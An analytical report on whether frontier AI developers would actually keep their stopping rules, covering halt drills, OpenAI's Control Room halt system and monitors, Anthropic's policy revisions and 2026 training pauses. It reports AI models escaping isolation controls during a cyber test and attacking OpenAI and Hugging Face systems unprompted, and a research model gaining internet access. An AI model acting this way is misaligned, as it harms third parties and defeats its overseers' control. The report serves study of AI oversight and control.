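In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) "deprioritized" the drills in favour of continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards to find weaknesses. OpenAI called this approach more durable. That is a reasonable argument when it comes to safeguards, since a yearly exercise can be out of date after a few model releases. But while red-teaming shows engineers what to fix, it doesn't require executives to accept a delay.

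The same version still required OpenAI to halt further development of any model with critical abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI put less effort into practising such a halt.

### Anthropic's three emergencies

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, committed the company to pause scaling or delay deployment if its safety measures fell behind its models. Anthropic also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause. Without that preparation, a company might be unable to pay its bills during a pause.

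Anthropic (2024) promised procedures for three kinds of emergency, and exercises to check that it was ready for them:

- A model reaches a capability threshold, and the company has to pause training.
- A security incident, such as a theft, involves a model's weights.
- Users find a severe way around a released model's safeguards, and the company may have to restrict access.

Success in one of these exercises would be weak evidence of success in the others, because leaders face different commercial pressures in each. After a theft, they have strong reasons to act quickly. Restricting a released model upsets customers and reduces revenue, but the harm may already be visible. Pausing training can mean giving up a lead because of a danger that nobody outside the company has seen, so it is closest to the choice in the wargames.

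The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy still included the commitment to prepare for incidents. The company updated the policy again in February 2026, so the 2024 wording may no longer be current.

Restricting a released model also depends on people outside the company. *Deployment corrections* (2023), a paper on responding to dangerous models after release, recommends that developers and customers agree in advance that the developer may limit or withdraw access. Otherwise, a hospital that has built a service on the model might lose that service without warning. A realistic drill would include a few such customers.

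### Plans without rehearsals

Other developers have published stopping rules. Google DeepMind's framework calls for a response plan when early-warning tests suggest that a model is close to a critical capability level. Meta promised in February 2025 to stop developing a model that reached its critical risk threshold if it could not reduce the risk. xAI wrote the same year that it might temporarily shut down a system if keeping it running made a catastrophe more likely.

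Rehearsals are less common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists nine features that developers' policies tend to share. These include conditions for halting development, oversight inside and outside the company, and a process for updating the policy, but not practising a halt.

The law has mainly encouraged written plans. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but does not require them to rehearse. The incident provisions of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI cover tracking and reporting serious incidents.

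OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to comply with both. It describes a plan for detecting an incident, judging its severity, containing it and fixing the cause. Staff may hold a review afterwards, but the description doesn't include a rehearsal.

No developer appears to have published the date, scenario and result of a drill of its own stopping rule. For 16 months OpenAI recommended yearly drills, but it does not appear to have reported whether it held one. Anthropic does not appear to have reported what happened in its readiness exercises. The companies may have run useful drills in private, and they may have good reason to keep the details from attackers, but outsiders cannot count those drills as evidence that the rules work.

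### Companies playing themselves

Governments have run exercises in which AI companies take part as themselves. In June 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA brought together more than 50 AI experts from government and industry, including staff from OpenAI and Microsoft, to respond to a simulated security incident involving an AI system. It held a second exercise at the data company Scale AI that September. The exercises informed a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and the government should share information about such incidents.

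In these exercises, unlike in RAND's crisis committees, company staff could say for themselves what they knew and what help they needed. But the companies' interests mostly aligned, since they all benefit from a warning about an attack and none has to give up a model to share one. CISA did not publish a record of each decision, so the exercises provide little evidence of how a company would respond if officials asked it to stop training.

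The European exercises had the opposite problem, because officials had to consider acting against a developer that existed only in the script. A more useful exercise would have a real company's leaders play against officials who wanted them to stop.

### A halt in 35 seconds

The best public evidence of readiness concerns technical systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes safeguards from training to release, including a central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The system, which OpenAI had introduced earlier that month in *Control Room*, connects all the research jobs in which models produce output, including training, testing and data processing.

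凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how a halt works:

1. Monitoring models examine another model's reasoning and actions. Depending on the risk, they raise an alarm or pause the job themselves.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks to run the model, the software that handles such requests checks whether it still has permission.
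4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software keeps a temporary copy of each job's permissions. OpenAI is working to remove the delay. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers, so disabling the system does not let a model keep running. Control Room covers all research on frontier models, while public products have separate shutdown procedures.

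People and monitoring can take much longer than the machinery. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set a target of sending an alert within 30 minutes of the company's monitors flagging worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

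If the alert and the decision each take the full 30 minutes, the model could keep running for about an hour after the first flag. The 35 seconds would be about 1% of that time, so eliminating them would help much less than having the monitors pause more jobs automatically.

The 30-minute rule is a good subject for a drill because it makes stopping the default. A team that cannot agree on what an alarm means is supposed to pause the model. Observers could time the response and check whether staff accepted a weak explanation just before the deadline or hesitated to stop a colleague's expensive experiment in the middle of the night.

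### Being able to stop and choosing to

An emergency halt is usually easy to reverse. A company can stop one job for an hour, find that the alarm was false, and restart it. Keeping a promise to stop developing a dangerous model may require months of waiting while competitors release products and investors ask when work will resume. The 35-second figure is strong evidence about emergency halts but hardly any evidence about these longer pauses. OpenAI's actual pauses in August and September 2026 are better evidence of its willingness to pause.

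In the AI 2027 exercises, a company's chance of stopping a misaligned model was d × r, the chance that its tests reveal the danger times the chance that its leaders then act. A real company also has to make the halt work. If the halt succeeds with probability a, the company stops with probability:

d × r × a

Suppose d is 0.9, r is 0.3 and a is 0.95. The company then stops about 26% of the time. A perfect halt system would raise this only to 27%, whereas doubling leaders' willingness to stop would raise it to 51%. If a were only 0.2, improving the halt system would matter much more. These invented figures show why a company should drill the weakest part of the process, which may not be the part engineers find easiest to test.

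Better tools for stopping jobs can also make leaders more willing to do so. Leaders will want strong evidence before a halt that might destroy weeks of work, but they may act on a weaker warning if they can stop one job and leave the rest running. Automatic pauses take the first decision away from people, but somebody still decides whether to restart the job.

In July 2026, US Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)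 reported that Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill before the newly elected members took their seats.

Such a law would move some of the choice from the company to the government but would not settle how to make it. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objects that lawmakers have not made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off or when that would be justified. A joint drill could expose those gaps, for instance if officials ordered the shutdown of a model that the company's security team was using to fight the attack.

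### A drill that would test the choice

Testing willingness requires a drill in which stopping has a price and the people who could refuse are in the room. One version would work like this:

1. **Preparation.** Outside observers, perhaps from a government AI institute, choose a stopping rule from the company's current framework. They write the scenario and pick a date within a three-month period, without telling the leaders which day. The company commits in advance to publishing the outcome.
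2. **Live trigger.** The observers insert a realistic test result into the company's normal reporting system. It suggests that a model in training has crossed the threshold, but the evidence is strong rather than conclusive. A few staff know that the result is fake, so they can intervene if the drill begins to cause real harm.
3. **First decision.** The usual people assess the result and make a recommendation to the chief executive. If the answer is to stop, engineers pause a real training run for two days, so the company loses some time.
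4. **Rival release.** On the second day, the observers announce that a competitor has released a similar model with weaker safeguards. Customers are threatening to leave, and the simulated pause will have to last three more months.
5. **Board and investors.** Directors and representatives of major investors question the chief executive, who must decide whether to continue the pause. The directors then use whatever power they really have to overrule the decision.
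6. **Publication.** The observers report the date, scenario, rule, main decisions and response times. They remove details that would help an attacker but include any failure to follow the rule.

The rival's release should test the exact wording of the company's promise. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, allows it to reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Leaders who reduced safeguards would be following the rule only if they met all these conditions, so those who acted on a rumour would fail the drill.

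The fake result might make employees stop trusting genuine alarms, and investors could trade on what they believed was real news. The company could reduce these risks by telling the directors and investors beforehand that it was a drill. They would then probably behave more carefully, but the company would still lose two days of training.

Leaders would probably guess that they were being tested, and they would want to look responsible. A pass would therefore be weaker evidence than a failure. Suppose that half of all companies would really stop. Those companies pass the drill 95% of the time, and the others pass 70% of the time because people are watching. The chance that a company would really stop is then:

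- **After a pass:** (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 58%.
- **After a failure:** (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 14%.

A pass would be more informative if stopping were a greater sacrifice for the company. If the pause lost companies valuable training time, and only 30% of the unwilling ones passed as a result, a pass would raise the estimate to 76%. Companies might refuse to take part in such a drill, so regulators or large customers might have to require it.

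The company has to promise to publish the results before the drill, because if it could decide afterwards, it would be tempted to release only its successes. Including the rival's release in some years' drills and not in others would show roughly how much competition affected the decision, though with one leadership team and one drill a year, separating that effect from chance would take a long time. Several developers using the same scenario would learn faster, and each could see whether its rivals had also kept the pause.

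## What developers did when their own commitments were tested

In 2026, leading AI developers faced real versions of choices that players make in the games. Their models approached thresholds in the companies' own safety frameworks, AI agents broke out of a test at OpenAI, and competitors were close behind. The games suggest five predictions about how companies would behave under this pressure:

| Prediction | Score by early December 2026 | Main reason |
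|---|---|---|
| Companies stress safety in public and cut it in private | Mixed | OpenAI reportedly broke up a safety team, but OpenAI and Anthropic also moved resources into safety |
| No company delays for safety | Wrong as stated | OpenAI paused training twice, and Anthropic postponed a training run |
| Companies loosen their rules as rivals get close | Mostly right | Three developers made some promises depend on what rivals do, though they also added new requirements |
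| Safety pacts between companies fail | Untested | Leaders called for a joint slowdown but have announced no binding pact |
| Companies trade weapons work for government favour | Wrong for Anthropic | It refused the Pentagon's terms and paid for it |

Two of these predictions go beyond what happened in the games. Companies in Intelligence Rising had no written frameworks to loosen, so the third prediction extrapolates from players cutting corners when rivals closed in. The finding that no team delayed was about finished RTAI, which no real developer has yet had to decide whether to deploy.

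### Exceptions for reckless rivals

OpenAI's 2023 framework tied its safeguards to the abilities of its own models, whatever other companies did. When OpenAI announced the April 2025 version, it wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One of its conditions for doing so was that its own safeguards stay stronger than the rival's.

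OpenAI reasoned that such a release would already have raised the risk to the world, so its own safeguards would prevent less harm. This makes sense for misuse, because blocking help with a cyberattack in OpenAI's model achieves little if criminals can get the same help from a competitor's unprotected model. The argument is much weaker for misalignment, because a second uncontrollable AI adds to the danger from the first. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any adjustment under this clause.

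Google DeepMind went further in February 2025 with the second version of its framework. It presented the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It also added an approach to AI systems that deliberately undermine human control. A third version, in September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to some large deployments inside the company.

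### What Anthropic's rewrite did to the promise to pause

Anthropic had made the clearest promise to pause, and it changed that promise the most. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, whose system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's scaling outran its safety procedures. GovAI's analysis of the change, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also treats the old policy as a commitment to pause.

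Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It lists what every frontier developer should do at each capability threshold, but Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The duty to delay survives in two situations:

| Situation | Must Anthropic delay if it cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained? |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
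| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Yes, until its own precautions are at least as good |
| Competitors are close, and at least one has weak safeguards | No |

The last row describes the race in most of the games. The condition in the second row is also hard to satisfy, because it covers every relevant competitor. If each of five rivals had an independent 90% chance of meeting the standard, all five would meet it only 59% of the time.

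Anthropic's rule also differs from OpenAI's in what it requires when the company knows little about its rivals. OpenAI must keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has behaved recklessly, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it has good evidence that it is well ahead or that its rivals are careful.

The new policy does make it harder for Anthropic to continue quietly. If the company justifies going ahead largely because other companies' systems are already dangerous, it must explain this in a risk report approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. In April 2026, a further update clarified that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, though it no longer promised to do so.

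Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The tests were not enough to show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.
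- **Politics.** Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and the US federal government had made little progress on AI safety.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** Anthropic cited a RAND report's judgement that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

Anthropic also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition", according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

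That argument depends on how much influence a company loses by pausing. In the worked example based on Intelligence Rising, one company's extra safety research raised the chance that both systems were safe from 0.36 to 0.54, even though its rival did none. Pausing unilaterally makes the world less safe only if the lost influence outweighs a safety gain of that kind.

The new policy includes a threshold for AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet this threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, in a filing quoted by Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. METR, an outside evaluator, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from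 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The earlier versions would have required Anthropic to stop if it crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards. Version 3 would require a delay only in the two situations above, neither of which seems to apply while several companies are so close together. The clearest test of the earlier commitment to stop may therefore have come nine months after Anthropic withdrew it.

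### Counting the changes in both directions

Anthropic's changelog makes it possible to count changes in both directions. Versions 3.1 and 3.3 mostly clarified the text or redefined thresholds in ways that are hard to classify, which leaves these:

| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; fixed safety margins for tests dropped; signs that a model could copy itself and survive unaided no longer trigger stricter safeguards automatically | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; a duty to argue that each model is well below the thresholds; more internal and outside scrutiny |
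| 2.1, March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for help with state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | – |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Promise to pause regardless of rivals removed | Risk reports every three to six months; outside review of some reports; public safety goals |
| 3.2, April 2026 | – | Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
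| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower threshold for AI research; fewer staff see unredacted risk reports; reports may leave out the latest 30 days | Duty to disclose that a public report has redactions |

That makes nine changes in each direction, though grouping them differently would give another total. The changes also vary greatly in importance. Six of the nine stricter ones give other people more information or oversight, but none of those six requires Anthropic to stop anything, whereas the removed promise did.

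Anthropic's July 2026 change to the research threshold shows how a technical definition can decide whether a trigger occurs. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its former pace without AI tools, but the tools keep it at the old pace. The tools have doubled the speed of progress from what it would otherwise have been, but under the revised definition the company has not crossed the threshold, because progress has not accelerated overall. Anthropic argues that a steady trend like this is likely to stay steady, and says it wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement.

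OpenAI mostly made its rules stricter in 2026. In August it began rewriting its framework after its Astra model neared the critical threshold for cyber abilities, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing" any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, though the company was still working on a framework to make this a rule. By November, OpenAI required a review before a model could move from research to staff use, and another before release.

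### Erosion or learning

Many critics think the revisions weakened the commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong forum discussion, includes an acknowledgement that people could easily have thought the policy bound Anthropic to pause. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had said exactly this more than a dozen times and had invited the commenter to hold the company to it.

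The timing supports these critics. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that its latest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. It published the rewrite two weeks later. In May 2025, it stopped requiring a security standard to cover sophisticated insiders, the same month it first applied that standard to a model. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from If Anyone Builds It, accuses the company of changing its commitments at the last minute when it cannot meet them.

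Other revisions look more like learning. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, because the short deadline had made staff run frequent tests instead of better ones. It also dropped a required safety margin after finding that nobody could yet estimate it reliably. A company writing rules for technology that does not exist yet will get some wrong, and following a bad rule exactly would waste effort that could go into a better safeguard.

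Anthropic also kept a promise when the evidence was ambiguous. In May 2025 it activated the stricter safeguards, although it could not show that its models had definitely crossed the biological weapons threshold. The safeguards included classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers. The company says the burden was reasonable, so this case shows that it would follow a moderately burdensome rule. It is weaker evidence that the company would follow a rule that stopped training for months.

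If a company revises a rule because it has learned that the rule was badly drawn, it should be able to identify the flaw and adopt a replacement that protects against the same danger. The change to the six-month testing interval meets this standard because the tests continue. Replacing the promise to pause with risk reports and public goals does not, because they inform people about a danger without obliging anyone to stop. On this evidence, erosion explains this revision, the most important one, better than learning does, even though Anthropic described the flaws openly.

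The insider exclusion is harder to classify. Anthropic argued that the main biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a few dishonest employees were unlikely to cause this. That could be correct, and the convenient timing could be a coincidence. A public assessment by independent security experts before the change would have been useful evidence.

Requiring Anthropic to announce any loosening of its policy 90 days ahead would also help. Its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the trust, and the company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. With a notice period, it could still correct bad rules, but it could not loosen one just before it applied. Stricter rules could take effect immediately.

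### OpenAI's two pauses

The strongest evidence against the games comes from OpenAI. During an internal test of cyber abilities in the summer of 2026, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.

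On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. It also shifted resources towards safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI attributed its concern to the Hugging Face attack and to preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber abilities. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) focused on the attack, but the evidence about Astra matters more for judging whether a written promise worked.

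In August OpenAI did not yet know whether Astra had reached the critical level, so it was not clear that the framework's rule about halting development of such models had taken effect. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had therefore slowed some of its work before it was certain that its own trigger had been met. This is the closest example in the record of a conditional safety commitment working as intended, although OpenAI stopped only part of its training.

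OpenAI paused a second time, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. That went well beyond its 30-minute rule for serious alerts, which required at most pausing the activity behind the alert. OpenAI later cut off live internet access for frontier training.

OpenAI has not published how much money or progress it lost in either pause. Some of the later precautions require ongoing resources. Constantin reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work.

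### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November 2026 to January 2027. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted more time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not ready by January.

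The three cases differ in what set them off and in how far a written rule required them:

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What stopped** | Some reinforcement learning | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Pretraining of the next model |
| **Length** | Two weeks | 11 days | At least six weeks |
| **Trigger** | The Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra | A research model's internet access | None; the company wanted more time |
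| **Required by a written rule** | Not clearly, but a rule was about to apply | At most in part | No |

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would lose half of a three-month lead. The real loss is probably smaller, since a company can still sell and improve its existing models while it postpones pretraining a new one.

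The delay also let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before the announcement, and its shares were up about 8% in early trading that day. Investors did not obviously react badly, though other factors could have moved the price.

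These pauses show that competition does not always prevent a developer from slowing down. They are consistent with the narrower finding about finished RTAI systems, because all three resemble the earlier pauses that players accepted in a few games. The real pauses were also short, and a company willing to wait six weeks might still refuse to wait a year.

### Models kept from the public

Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times. A company gives up revenue when it withholds a finished model, so withholding one comes closer to the choice that players refused to make. But the company can still keep racing if its researchers use the withheld model to build the next one.

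In November 2026, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

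Anthropic's new waiting period partly addresses internal use. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use the model for research to make future models more capable. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the offer wholly inadequate and imagines that only six generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from dangerous capabilities. The waiting periods would then add at most 84 days in total, compared with 360 to 540 days under Amodei's recommendation.

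The accounts of employees' fears do not fit the simplest version of the first prediction. In the games, companies urged governments to take safety seriously while neglecting it themselves. At the real companies, some staff seem more alarmed in private than their employers are in public. The leaders, who decide what to train and release, may weigh the danger differently.

There is some evidence of unannounced cuts to safety work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Either way, OpenAI was spending heavily on monitoring a month later.

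Anthropic publicly promised to build an internal method that could find ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it paid to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it finished in October 2026, almost three months ahead of schedule. This is evidence of real work on safety, but keeping the promise did not require the company to weaken its position against any rival.

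Amodei also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't. Outsiders can rarely check such claims, but that may change. Anthropic has agreed to give METR evaluators access similar to an employee's, which could let them see whether safety work continues when it becomes inconvenient.

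### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic refused the kind of weapons deal that some American companies accept in Intelligence Rising. It sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026. A month earlier, another federal court had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic kept to its position despite being penalized, which is stronger evidence of how a developer will act than a published principle. But it is only one company, and the government can ask other developers if one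 refuses.

### Slowing down if others do

In September 2026, Amodei called for developers to improve AI's capabilities more slowly. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) says he was convinced because AI had begun to drastically speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned group of agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet.

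He proposed three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators ongoing access to their work, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes a later agreement easier to verify but does not require anyone to slow down.

Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that leaders of other large AI companies soon also supported a slowdown. OpenAI backed collective action among the leading developers, along with government measures to change their incentives and monitor them. On 30 November, its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They also supported limiting how capable superintelligence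 becomes relative to people, but argued that companies should keep building smarter AI.

In a second essay published the same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of AI self-improvement and control the overall pace of frontier development. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

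If these leaders mean what they say, they are in a stag hunt, where each would slow down if confident that the others would too. They might instead be in a prisoner's dilemma and find it useful to sound cooperative. Their statements fit both, because a company gives up nothing by offering to slow down on a condition it does not expect its rivals to meet. Signing an agreement with a fixed trigger and giving inspectors the power to report a breach would be much better evidence that a leader was sincere.

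The games produced few pacts, and most of those needed a government's help. Real companies seem to be in a similar position so far. Amodei says some of the most useful forms of coordination between developers are legally difficult and will need government support, so the first real pact may depend as much on officials as on the companies.
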